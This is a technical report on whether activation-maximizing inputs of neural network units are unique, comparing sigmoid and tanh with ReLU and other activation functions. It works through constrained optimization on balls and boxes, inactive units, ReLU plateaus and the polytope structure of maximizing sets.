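# Is the Input That Maximizes a Neural Network Unit Unique? Sigmoid and Tanh Compared with ReLU

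## What is an activation-maximizing input, and what would make it unique?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one unit of a trained network, meaning one number that the network computes on the way from input to output, and searches for the input that makes this number as large as possible. When the inputs are images, the result is also an image, now usually called a feature visualization, and people read it as a description of what the unit responds to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique.

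Treating one picture as the description of a unit is easiest to justify if only that picture maximizes the unit. A common claim is that uniqueness depends on the unit's activation function, the last step in its computation. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (Paria, Santara et al., 2016) makes this claim in passing while defining its terms. According to the paper, the maximizing input is unique for invertible functions such as sigmoid and tanh, but there can be several for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is not invertible. The paper offers no proof and applies the claim to units in general, including those deep inside a network.

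### Units and their activation functions

A standard unit works in two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This sum is the pre-activation. The unit then applies its activation function f and outputs f(z). Three choices of f matter here.

| Activation function | Formula | Output | Strictly increasing? |
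|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1, never reaching either | yes |
| Tanh | tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | between −1 and 1, never reaching either | yes |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 or any positive number | only above zero |

A function is strictly increasing if a larger z always gives a larger output. Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, so it is strictly increasing too. ReLU is flat for negative z, where it always outputs 0. Some newer functions fit neither description. GELU, which the language model BERT uses, falls slightly before it rises.

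A network stacks such units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as inputs. In the first layer, z is a weighted sum of pixel values. In later layers, z is a weighted sum of activation function outputs, and as a function of the image it can have many local maxima and minima.

Researchers also maximize quantities other than a single neuron's value. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists a neuron at one image position, a whole channel (the same neuron repeated across all positions), a class score and a class probability. *SALVE* (2025) maximizes features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. Each of these quantities is a single number for a given input, and this report uses "unit" for all of them.

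### The search problem and why it needs a limit

Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as

x_max = argmax h(θ, x) over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

θ stands for the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed, and h is the unit's activation. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a number the researcher chooses. In their experiments, they set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset and rescaled the image to that norm after every step of the search.

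The formulation has barely changed since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Their wording is close to that of 2009, but their formula puts no condition on x. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) also writes the method as an argmax, but restricts it to a stated set of inputs and subtracts a penalty term. The allowed set is the set of inputs the search may choose from.

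Without any limit on x, the problem often has no solution. If a first-layer unit receives t times its own weight vector as input, its pre-activation is t‖w‖² + b, which grows without bound as t increases. With ReLU, the output also grows without bound. With sigmoid, the output approaches 1 but never reaches it, so neither unit has a maximizing input. In the lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng (2011) therefore explains that the question needs a constraint to have a non-trivial answer, and Paria and colleagues fix the norm at 1 for the same reason.

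If the allowed set of inputs is closed and bounded, at least one maximizing input exists. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function reaches its highest value somewhere on such a set, and sigmoid, tanh and ReLU are all continuous. There may be more than one maximizing input, depending partly on the shape of the allowed set.

Ng allows all inputs in the ball ‖x‖ ≤ 1. Erhan and colleagues write "bounded norm", which also describes a ball, but their equation allows only inputs on its surface. This difference can affect whether the maximizing input is unique. Suppose a network has a single input x, two ReLU units computing max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a second-layer unit that subtracts both from 2, giving 2 − |x|. On the ball from −1 to 1, the only maximizing input is x = 0. The surface of that ball consists of the two points −1 and 1, which both give the value 1, so both are maximizing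 inputs there.

The usual alternative is a box, in which each pixel must stay within a fixed range, for example 0 to 1. A ball instead limits the pixels' combined size, so raising one pixel leaves less room for the others. For a first-layer unit with weights (3, 4) and no bias, the best input in the ball of radius 1 is (0.6, 0.8), with pre-activation 5. In the box, it is the corner (1, 1), with pre-activation 7. If the second weight is changed to zero, the ball still has one best input, (1, 0), but the whole edge of the box where the first pixel is 1 is equally good, because the second pixel no longer affects the unit. This difference does not depend on the activation function. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 on images of handwritten digits. They got worse results and argued that a picture meant to resemble a filter need not be a valid image.

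Much of the later work replaces the hard limit with a penalty. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) writes the objective as the activation minus a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images. *SALVE*, for instance, penalizes the squared norm and the total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. The resulting image maximizes the activation minus the penalty, so it generally does not maximize the activation itself.

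There can also be more than one maximizing input when a penalty replaces a hard limit on the input. Suppose a sigmoid unit has one input, weight 20 and bias −10. Its output is strictly increasing in x, so on the interval from −1 to 1 the only maximizing input is x = 1. If we remove the limit and subtract a penalty of λx² instead, then at a value of λ close to 2.47 the objective has two equally high peaks, one just above x = 0 and one near x = 0.58.

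### Before or after the activation function

The word "activation" has two meanings in this literature. Ng defines it as the unit's output, f(z). Erhan and colleagues define it in a footnote as z, the total input from the previous layer plus the bias. Their networks were made of sigmoid units, but maximizing z involves only the sigmoids in the layers below the chosen unit, not the unit's own. Paria and colleagues use the output. They have to, because a claim about how the unit's own activation function affects its maximizing input is meaningless if the search never applies that function.

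Maximizing a sigmoid or tanh unit's output gives the same inputs as maximizing its pre-activation, because both functions are strictly increasing. Applying either function therefore doesn't change whether the maximizing input is unique. The same is true of ReLU if some allowed input gives a positive pre-activation. Otherwise, the output is 0 for every allowed input, so every allowed input maximizes it.

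The choice between maximizing the output and maximizing the pre-activation does affect the search. The usual method is gradient ascent, which starts from random noise, computes how the unit's value changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction of increase, and repeats. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.00005 at z = 10. A search on the output therefore nearly stops at large z, while a search on the pre-activation would continue at full speed. ReLU's slope is zero for negative z, so the gradient of its output gives no direction in which to move.

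A class probability depends on the scores of all the classes, because softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives one image scores of 5 and 4, and another image scores of 3 and −2. The first image has the higher score for the first class, but its probability for that class is only 0.73, compared with 0.99 for the second image. Olah and colleagues observe that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. Zhu and Cangelosi maximize the scores before softmax for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues argue that maximizing the probability can also be useful, because an image that maximizes a raw score may activate related classes just as strongly. In their example, the image for the hartebeest also activates the unit for the impala.

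### Ties, local maxima and unfinished searches

A unit has more than one maximizing input only if different inputs reach the same value and no other input in the allowed set exceeds it. Two runs of gradient ascent can therefore start from different noise and end in different pictures even if the maximizing input is unique. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) derives the maximizers of functions built from ReLU units on the unit sphere and finds that they can form a single point, a finite set or a continuum. In one of its cases, the maximum is reached at one of two opposite points, at both if two sums are equal, or at every point at right angles to a given direction.

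The two pictures may instead be local maxima, inputs where no small change increases the unit's activation. A unit can have many local maxima below its highest one, and where gradient ascent stops depends on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues recognized that their problem is in general non-convex, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the global maximum. They suggested that researchers who find several local maxima could average them, keep the best one or display them all. Displaying them all may well tell a reader more about the unit, but it does not show that the unit has more than one maximizing input.

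Or the runs may have stopped before reaching even a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation was no longer rising much. Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping at a chosen activation or after a set number of steps, and Zhu and Cangelosi always take 1,000 steps. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their images, but noticed that the result seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. They explained that the search had not converged and was moving very slowly.

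If the two runs reach different final activations, the image with the lower activation is not a maximizing input. If the activations are equal, the two images may tie for the maximum, or a third image that neither run came near may have a higher activation. Agreement among many runs, such as Erhan and colleagues reported for small images, is evidence about the shape of the optimization landscape, but it doesn't prove that the maximizing input is unique.

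### Why an invertible activation function does not make the unit invertible

Paria and colleagues connect uniqueness to invertibility, and sigmoid and tanh are indeed invertible. *Distributed Layer-Partitioned Training for Privacy-Preserved Deep Learning* (2019), a study of whether someone who sees a network's intermediate outputs could reconstruct private data, gives their inverses. For an output y, the pre-activation is −ln(1/y − 1) with sigmoid and ½[ln(1 + y) − ln(1 − y)] with tanh. With ReLU, one can recover the pre-activation only from a positive output.

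This recovers the pre-activation, not the image. If a sigmoid unit outputs 0.9, its pre-activation was about 2.2. A handwritten digit in the standard format has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so for a first-layer unit, w·x + b = 2.2 is one equation in 784 unknowns, and infinitely many images satisfy it. The reconstruction in the 2019 paper needs the outputs of many units, enough to form a solvable system of equations. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) also studies whole layers. It examines when the preimage of a layer's output, the set of all inputs that lead to it, is a single point and when it has finite or infinite volume. Invertible activation functions help with whole layers but do little for a single unit.

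If a network's activation functions are continuous, a unit at any depth takes every value strictly between its minimum and maximum on a ball of two or more dimensions at infinitely many inputs. For any such value v, some input a in the ball gives less than v and another input c gives more. Along any continuous path from a to c within the ball, the unit's value changes continuously, so it equals v at some point. There are infinitely many such paths that share only their endpoints, and each contains a different input with value v.

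The argument fails at the highest value because no path has to pass through it, so the input that produces this value can be unique. For a first-layer unit, this uniqueness comes from the ball's curved boundary. With weights (3, 4) and a ball of radius 1, which is a disc in two dimensions, the inputs with pre-activation 4 form a line segment of length 1.2. The segment shortens as the pre-activation rises, and at 5 it becomes the single point (0.6, 0.8). Applying a sigmoid changes 4 to 0.982 and 5 to 0.993 but doesn't move the segment or the point.

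## When does a single unit have exactly one maximizing input?

A unit in a network's first layer reads the pixels directly, and its output is f(w·x + b). If at least one weight is nonzero, f is strictly increasing, and the allowed inputs are those with ‖x‖ ≤ ρ, the unit has exactly one maximizing input. The proof has two steps, and only the first depends on the activation function.

### A strictly increasing function preserves the order of inputs

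If x* has the highest pre-activation in the allowed set, then z(x) ≤ z(x*) for every allowed input x, where z(x) is the unit's pre-activation on x. Since the activation function f is strictly increasing, f(z(x)) ≤ f(z(x*)), so x* also maximizes the unit's output.

Conversely, suppose some input maximizes the output but not the pre-activation. Then another allowed input has a higher pre-activation and so a higher output, which is a contradiction. The output and the pre-activation therefore have the same maximizing inputs.

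Erhan and colleagues relied on this property when they applied activation maximization to a deep belief network, whose units switch on with a probability that rises with the pre-activation z. An input that maximizes z therefore also makes the unit most likely to switch on, at least approximately. This holds however z depends on the input x, and so at any depth, although ReLU units in earlier layers can give z itself several maximizing inputs.

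### On a ball, the best input points along the weights

The second step finds the input with the highest pre-activation. The bias adds the same amount for every input, so only w·x matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·x is at most ‖w‖‖x‖, and the two are equal only if x is zero or points in the same direction as w. No allowed input has a norm above ρ, so

w·x ≤ ‖w‖‖x‖ ≤ ρ‖w‖

An input reaches the value on the right only if it points in the direction of w and has norm ρ. Exactly one input does both:

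x* = ρw/‖w‖

The unit's pre-activation at x* is ρ‖w‖ + b. Because x* lies on the surface of the ball, it is also the only maximizing input if the search covers only the surface, as in Erhan and colleagues' formula.

Expanding ‖x − x*‖² shows that an input at distance d from x* has a pre-activation at least ‖w‖d²/(2ρ) below the maximum. For weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the maximizing input is (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance from it to (0.8, 0.6) is 0.08, so the pre-activation at (0.8, 0.6) must be at least 5 × 0.08/2 = 0.2 below the maximum. It is exactly 0.2 below, at 4.8 instead of 5. At a distance of 0.1 the difference can be as small as 0.025, so many other inputs come close to the maximum.

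Ng gives this closed form for ρ = 1, in which each pixel equals its weight divided by the norm of all the weights, and leaves the proof as an exercise. Ng applied it to 100 hidden units of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, after training on 10 × 10 patches of natural images. The resulting images showed edges at different positions and orientations. Erhan and colleagues likewise state that the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter (the weights displayed as an image), so no search is necessary.

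### The shape of the allowed set

The maximizing input is unique because the unit computes a weighted sum and the set of allowed inputs is round. A strictly increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid, preserves this uniqueness. The second step doesn't use the sigmoid, so a unit with no activation function would have the same single maximizing input on the ball.

On a box, each pixel contributes to the weighted sum separately. The sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every pixel with a negative weight is at the bottom. Ties in the weighted sum therefore arise only if a weight is zero, as in the earlier example with weights (3, 0). Zero weights are common. For example, a first-layer neuron with a 3 × 3 filter in a convolutional network depends on only 27 of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image. The other 3,045 can vary anywhere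 within a box without changing the sum, but the single best image on a ball sets them all to zero.

The box solution is well known from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed each pixel to change by at most ε. The change that raises a weighted sum most then shifts each pixel by ε times the sign of its weight. They note that this solution is exact for logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit. They trained such a unit to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction. It was hard to see any relation between the pattern of signs and 3s or 7s. The pattern keeps only the sign of each weight, whereas the best input on a ball also keeps the weights'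 relative sizes.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives explicit maximizers for a family of norms. Besides the ball and the box, it covers the set where the absolute pixel values add up to at most 1, which is a diamond in two dimensions. On this set, the weighted sum is largest when everything is on the pixel with the largest weight. For weights (3, 4), the maximizer is (0, 1). For weights (4, 4), every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives a sum of 4, and the paper's formula returns the midpoint of that edge. So the diamond has ties when the largest weights are equal in size, and the box has them when a weight is zero.

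The ball avoids both problems because its boundary contains no straight segments. Suppose two different inputs in the ball tied for the highest weighted sum. Their midpoint would have the same sum and lie strictly inside the ball, so a small step from it in the direction of w would stay in the ball and increase the sum. This is impossible because the sum was already the highest. The same reasoning applies to an ellipsoid or any other convex shape whose boundary has no straight segments.

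### A ReLU unit has one maximizing input or ties everywhere

ReLU is not strictly increasing, so the first step of the proof does not apply to it. The second step still applies because it concerns only the pre-activation. Let M = ρ‖w‖ + b be the highest pre-activation on the ball.

If M is positive, the unit outputs M at x*. Every other allowed input has a pre-activation below M, so the unit outputs either that lower number or zero, both of which are less than M. The maximizing input is therefore x* alone, as for sigmoid and tanh.

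If M is zero or negative, no allowed input has a positive pre-activation. The unit is then inactive. It outputs zero for every allowed input, so every allowed input is a maximizing input. On a ball, a single ReLU unit is maximized by either exactly one allowed input or all of them.

A ReLU unit has exactly one maximizing input only if its bias b is greater than −ρ‖w‖. With weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1, for example, a unit with a bias of −5 or lower outputs zero for every allowed input. Ng ignores the bias when deriving the maximizing input. This doesn't affect the result for the sigmoid units in those notes, but for a ReLU unit the bias determines whether the formula gives the only maximizing input or one of infinitely many.

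Whether a unit is inactive also depends on the allowed set. With a bias of −6, the same unit is inactive on the ball of radius 1 but becomes active once the radius ρ exceeds 1.2. On the box where both pixels range from 0 to 1, its highest pre-activation is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, and its only maximizing input is the corner (1, 1).

### How common inactive units are

Inactive units matter to engineers who want smaller networks, because removing them does not change the network's output. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) calls a unit stably inactive if its highest pre-activation over all valid inputs is at most zero, and stably active if its lowest is at least zero. The paper points out that for any unit with non-zero weights, some conceivable inputs would switch it on and others would switch it off. The valid inputs may all belong to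 one of these groups.

Proving that a unit is stable requires ruling out every valid input that would change its state, which was done with an optimization method called mixed-integer linear programming. Proving that a unit isn't stable takes only one valid input that activates it and one that does not. The networks tested were fully connected image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits whose valid inputs form a box with every pixel between 0 and 1.

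Almost nothing could be removed from networks trained without a penalty on the size of the weights. With a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, around 20% of the units could be removed from sufficiently large digit classifiers that were as accurate as the unpenalized ones. That figure includes both units that are always on and units that are always off. In these experiments, ties across the whole allowed set were rare without the penalty and affected at most a minority of units with it.

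Checking units only on data gives higher counts. When Serra and colleagues ran the training images through their digit classifiers, an average of 31.93% of units never changed state. Few of those changed state on the test images, but another allowed input might still activate them.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), a later paper on compression, removes units that are almost always off. It calls a unit almost stable if, for example, the unit is in the same state for at least 99% of a batch of sampled inputs. A unit that is almost always off can still have a unique maximizing input. With weights (3, 4) and a bias of −4.9, a ReLU unit is positive on only 0.17% of the disc of radius 1, but its only maximizing input there is (0.6, 0.8), where its output is 0.1.

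Sigmoid units can also be inactive, but this doesn't produce ties. Ng trains his autoencoder with a penalty that keeps each hidden unit's average output near a small value such as 0.05, and he calls a unit inactive when its output is close to zero. Even then, a sigmoid unit's output still rises with its pre-activation, so its maximizing input on a ball remains unique.

### Other activation functions

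The ReLU argument extends to any activation function f. On the ball, the pre-activation takes every value from b − ρ‖w‖ to b + ρ‖w‖. Only x* gives the largest value, and only −x* gives the smallest. As before, if there are at least two pixels, infinitely many inputs share each value in between. The unit therefore has one maximizing input if f is highest at only one end of this interval, and infinitely many if f is highest anywhere inside it.

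The table applies this to weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1. The pre-activation ranges from −7 to 3 with a bias of −2, and from −11 to −1 with a bias of −6.

| Activation function | Strictly increasing? | Bias −2: maximizing input and value | Bias −6: maximizing input and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | yes | (0.6, 0.8), 0.953 | (0.6, 0.8), 0.269 |
| Tanh | yes | (0.6, 0.8), 0.995 | (0.6, 0.8), −0.762 |
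| ReLU | only above zero | (0.6, 0.8), 3 | every allowed input, 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01 below zero) | yes | (0.6, 0.8), 3 | (0.6, 0.8), −0.01 |
| PLU | yes | (0.6, 0.8), 1.2 | (0.6, 0.8), −1 |
| GELU | no | (0.6, 0.8), 2.996 | (−0.6, −0.8), just below 0 |
| SiLU | no | (0.6, 0.8), 2.858 | (−0.6, −0.8), −0.0002 |

With a bias of −2, all seven functions select the same input. The differences appear only when every allowed input has a negative pre-activation.

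Leaky ReLU returns z for positive z and a small fraction of z for negative z. Like ReLU, it has two straight pieces, but neither is flat. Nicolae (2018), in *PLU*, notes that leaky ReLU is invertible and ReLU is not. Nicolae's own function, PLU, imitates tanh with three straight pieces, all with positive slopes. A unit that uses leaky ReLU or PLU has exactly one maximizing input at either bias. In a single unit, ReLU's ties therefore come from its flat piece, not from piecewise linearity alone.

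Unlike ReLU, GELU and SiLU give negative outputs when the pre-activation z is negative. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. SiLU is z·σ(z). *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) treats all three functions as z multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. For negative z, ReLU's gate is 0, which makes its output 0, while the gates of GELU and SiLU stay above 0. Once z is negative enough, making it more negative shrinks these gates faster than it increases the size of z, so the output rises back towards 0.

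Both functions therefore have a dip below zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) gives GELU's lowest value as about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, give SiLU's as about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28. When the bias is −6, an input that matches the weights has a pre-activation of −1, which is in the dip. The opposite input has a pre-activation of −11, where the output is almost zero. That output is higher than the one in the dip, so the maximizing input is the negative of the weights.

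The maximizing input switches between (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) just below the bias at which a ReLU unit becomes inactive. For the SiLU unit, the switch happens at a bias of about −5.0009, the only bias at which both inputs maximize the unit. GELU's switch is so close to −5 that the two values are indistinguishable in ordinary computer arithmetic.

It is hard to say how often this happens in trained units. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) studied Swish, a version of SiLU with an adjustable steepness, and found that a large percentage of pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, in the region of the dip. But those are values on particular inputs. The input with the highest pre-activation in the whole allowed set can fail to maximize the unit only if that pre-activation is negative, which is a much stronger condition than some inputs having negative pre-activations.

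If an activation function has a peak, even a unit that responds strongly can have more than one maximizing input. Elfwing and colleagues also proposed dSiLU, the derivative of SiLU, which looks like a steep sigmoid but rises to about 1.1 at z ≈ 2.4 before falling back towards 1. With weights (3, 4) and a bias of −2, z reaches 3 within the disc, which is past the peak. The maximizing inputs are then all the points in the disc where 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≈ 4.4, and they form a segment about 0.95 long. In the experiments Elfwing and colleagues ran with a version of Tetris, the shallow network with dSiLU units had a higher average score than those with sigmoid, SiLU or ReLU units.

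These results all assume exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit numbers that many programs use, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. A sigmoid unit with weights (30, 40) and no bias outputs 1 on more than a quarter of the disc, so a program that compares outputs would report a tie among all those inputs. A ReLU unit with the same weights has no such flat region at its maximum. Comparing the sigmoid unit's pre-activations instead of its outputs avoids the ties caused by this rounding.

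### The least activating input

ReLU differs much more from the strictly increasing functions when a researcher looks for the input that activates a unit least. The earlier proof also applies to minimization, so a unit with sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU has the same minimizing inputs as its pre-activation. On the ball, the only one is −x* = −ρw/‖w‖. For the sigmoid unit with weights (3, 4), bias −2 and ρ = 1, it is (−0.6, −0.8), where the output is about 0.0009.

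With ReLU, if the lowest pre-activation on the ball, b − ρ‖w‖, is negative, every input in some region gives the minimum output of zero. With the same weights and bias, this region is the part of the disc where 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 2, about 75% of the disc's area. In a 784-dimensional ball, a unit with the same weight norm of 5 and the same bias of −2 outputs zero on all but a negligible fraction of the volume.

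A ReLU unit has a single minimizing input only if its pre-activation is never negative on the ball. In the example, this requires a bias of at least 5. The unit is then stably active in Serra and colleagues' sense, so its output equals its pre-activation across the ball, and its minimizing input is −x*.

GELU and SiLU units usually have more than one minimizing input too, though the tied inputs form a thinner set. With a bias of −2, the GELU unit's output is lowest where its pre-activation is about −0.75, and the inputs with that pre-activation form a segment 1.94 long across the disc. With a bias of −6, the pre-activation stays below −0.75, so the GELU unit has only one minimizing input, (0.6, 0.8), the input that best matches the weights.

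ReLU's lack of invertibility, which Paria and colleagues give as the reason it allows several answers, explains multiple minimizing inputs better than multiple maximizing ones. ReLU maps all negative pre-activations to zero, the lowest output the unit can produce. At the maximum, it loses no information unless the unit is inactive. Anyone studying what inhibits a ReLU unit can still get a single answer on the ball by minimizing its pre-activation, which can differ between inputs that produce the same output.

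## How do ReLU layers inside a network create many maximizing inputs?

A single ReLU unit loses information only when it outputs zero, its lowest value, so the loss seldom affects which input maximizes it. The loss can matter much more for a later unit that gives the ReLU unit a negative weight. The later unit may reach its highest value only when the ReLU unit outputs zero, and many inputs may produce that zero.

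Suppose two images produce the same pre-activations in a ReLU layer except at one unit, where the values are −0.2 and −5. That unit outputs 0 for both images, so the whole layer produces the same outputs for both. Unless the network has connections that skip the layer, every later unit depends only on those outputs and has the same value for both images. If one image maximizes a later unit, the other does too.

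### A tie along the edge of a box

Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a second-layer unit that computes

max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

The first term is at most 1, and equals 1 only when x₁ = 1. The second term subtracts nothing as long as x₂ is zero or negative. The unit's highest value is therefore 1, and every point on the line segment from (1, −1) to (1, 0) gives this value.

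If tanh replaces ReLU, the unit computes tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂), which keeps rising as x₂ falls from 0 to −1. So the only maximizing input is (1, −1), where the unit's value is 1.52. The contrast Paria and colleagues drew is correct in this example.

On the unit disc, the ReLU version has only one maximizing input, (1, 0). It still reaches its highest value only when x₁ = 1, and no other point in the disc satisfies that. Making x₂ negative leaves the second term unchanged but forces x₁ below 1. The tanh version also has a single maximizing input, at about (0.71, −0.71).

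### A plateau

A different unit has a tie on the disc as well:

max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 0.5)

For x₁ between 0 and 0.5, the second term is zero, so the unit's value is x₁. Once x₁ passes 0.5, both terms grow at the same rate, so the value stays at 0.5. Every point of the disc with x₁ ≥ 0.5 is therefore a maximizing input, and these points make up about 20% of the disc's area.

This tie occurs because the later unit subtracts one hidden unit's output from the other's. Both outputs, x₁ and x₁ − 0.5, change with x₁, but x₁ cancels in the subtraction. Negative pre-activations do not cause the tie, because both hidden units have positive pre-activations throughout the plateau. Leaky ReLU equals ReLU for positive pre-activations, so it gives the same plateau. Since leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, a strictly increasing activation function does not by itself guarantee a unique maximizing input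 in a network with more than one layer.

In a third example, the plateau does come from ReLU's flat piece. The unit 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) has the value 1 wherever both hidden units output 0, which is a quarter of the disc. If leaky ReLU replaces ReLU, the unit has only one maximizing input. The table compares the three units, where f is the activation function.

| Unit | Allowed set | Maximizing inputs with ReLU | Maximizing inputs with leaky ReLU (slope 0.01 below zero) |
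|---|---|---|---|
| f(x₁) − f(x₂) | box | the edge from (1, −1) to (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| f(x₁) − f(x₂) | disc | (1, 0) | about (1, −0.01) |
| f(x₁) − f(x₁ − 0.5) | disc | all points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 | all points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 |
| 1 − f(x₁) − f(x₂) | disc | all points with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | about (−0.71, −0.71) |

### How much the ties depend on exact weights

Small changes to the weights break the first two ties. If the first hidden unit on the box computes max(0, x₁ + 0.1x₂) instead of max(0, x₁), the only maximizing input is (1, 0), and the value at (1, −1) drops to 0.9. If the second example subtracts 0.99 times its second term, the only maximizing input on the disc is (1, 0), with a value of 0.505. The inputs on the old plateau no longer all tie, but their values are all within 1% of the maximum.

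The third example still has many maximizing inputs after a small change to a weight or bias. The change moves the borders of the region where both hidden units are off, but the region keeps a positive area and the unit is still highest there.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022), in *Local and Global Topological Complexity Measures of ReLU Neural Network Functions*, show that this pattern is general. They consider networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a final weighted sum. If one draws the weights at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the only plateaus are regions where every hidden unit is off. They also calculate how likely such a region is to exist somewhere in the input space, assuming that each hidden unit is equally likely to be on at either side of its boundary. For n inputs and m hidden units, the probability is

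[C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. The numerator counts the regions into which the m boundaries divide the input space. There are 2ᵐ ways to choose the side on which each unit is on, and each region is entirely off under exactly one of them. A plateau is certain if there are no more hidden units than inputs. With two inputs and ten hidden units, its probability is about 5.5%. In deeper networks the formula gives only a lower bound, and Grigsby and colleagues expect plateaus to be much more common than it suggests.

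A plateau is not necessarily a maximum. Just across each border of an all-off region, only one hidden unit is on. If its weight in the final unit is positive, the final unit's value is higher there than on the plateau. A network of this random kind with 784 pixels and 256 hidden units has an all-off region, and each hidden unit switches on across one of its borders. That region can be the maximum over the whole input space only if none of the 256 final weights is positive. If their signs were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Training does not leave the signs random, so some trained units may well reach their maximum on such a plateau, but the existence of an all-off region is little evidence that the maximum is there.

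Zero weights like those in the first example are common in convolutional networks, where each unit reads only a small patch of the image. If all the first-layer units that read a given pixel are off, that pixel can vary within the box without affecting any later unit, as long as those first-layer units stay off.

### The general form of the maximizing set

For any unit in a ReLU network, the maximizing inputs on a box form a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat sides, such as points, line segments, polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The proof goes through the network layer by layer.

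An on/off pattern assigns one state to each of the N ReLU units that feed the chosen unit, so there are at most 2ᴺ patterns. In the first layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias, so requiring it to be at least zero (on) or at most zero (off) is a linear inequality in the pixels. Under a fixed pattern, each first-layer unit outputs either its pre-activation or zero. The second-layer pre-activations are therefore also linear in the pixels, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

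The inputs in the box that fit a given pattern therefore satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a polytope P, which may be empty. On P, the chosen unit's pre-activation has the form g·x + c, where the vector g and the number c depend only on the pattern. The polytopes for all the patterns together cover the box.

Let M be the highest pre-activation on the box. The points of P with pre-activation M satisfy one more linear equation, g·x + c = M, so they also form a polytope. The union of these polytopes over all patterns contains every input with the highest pre-activation. If the chosen unit applies a ReLU, these are also its maximizing inputs, unless the unit is inactive on the whole box, in which case every input in the box maximizes it.

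If two maximizing inputs fit the same on/off pattern, every point on the line segment between them is also a maximizing input. If they fit different patterns, there can be non-maximizing inputs between them. For example, the unit max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) computes |x₁|, and its maximizing inputs on the box from −1 to 1 are two opposite edges. The same proof works for leaky ReLU and max pooling, which are also piecewise linear. On a ball, the maximizing inputs still form finitely many pieces, but some can have curved edges, as the plateau at x₁ ≥ 0.5 does.

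The proof suggests finding the maximum by listing the regions, maximizing a linear function on each and keeping the best results. The number of regions makes this impractical for large networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. They prove that even approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can be much faster in the worst case than going through the regions.

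Activation maximization can be much easier for small trained networks than in the worst case. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, solved it exactly for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of eight ReLU units each, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Their program has one yes/no variable for each ReLU unit, so a solution specifies which units are on as well as an image. They found a provably optimal image for each unit within a second. The images they printed showed no recognizable pattern.

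They did not report whether other images tied with these. The same kind of program could check this by fixing the unit's value at M and finding the lowest and highest values each pixel can take. The maximizing input is unique if those two values are equal for every pixel.

### All the inputs behind one layer output

Research on preimages examines how much information about its input a ReLU layer loses. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann et al., 2018) gave a test for whether the preimage of a particular layer output is a single point, a larger bounded set or an unbounded set.

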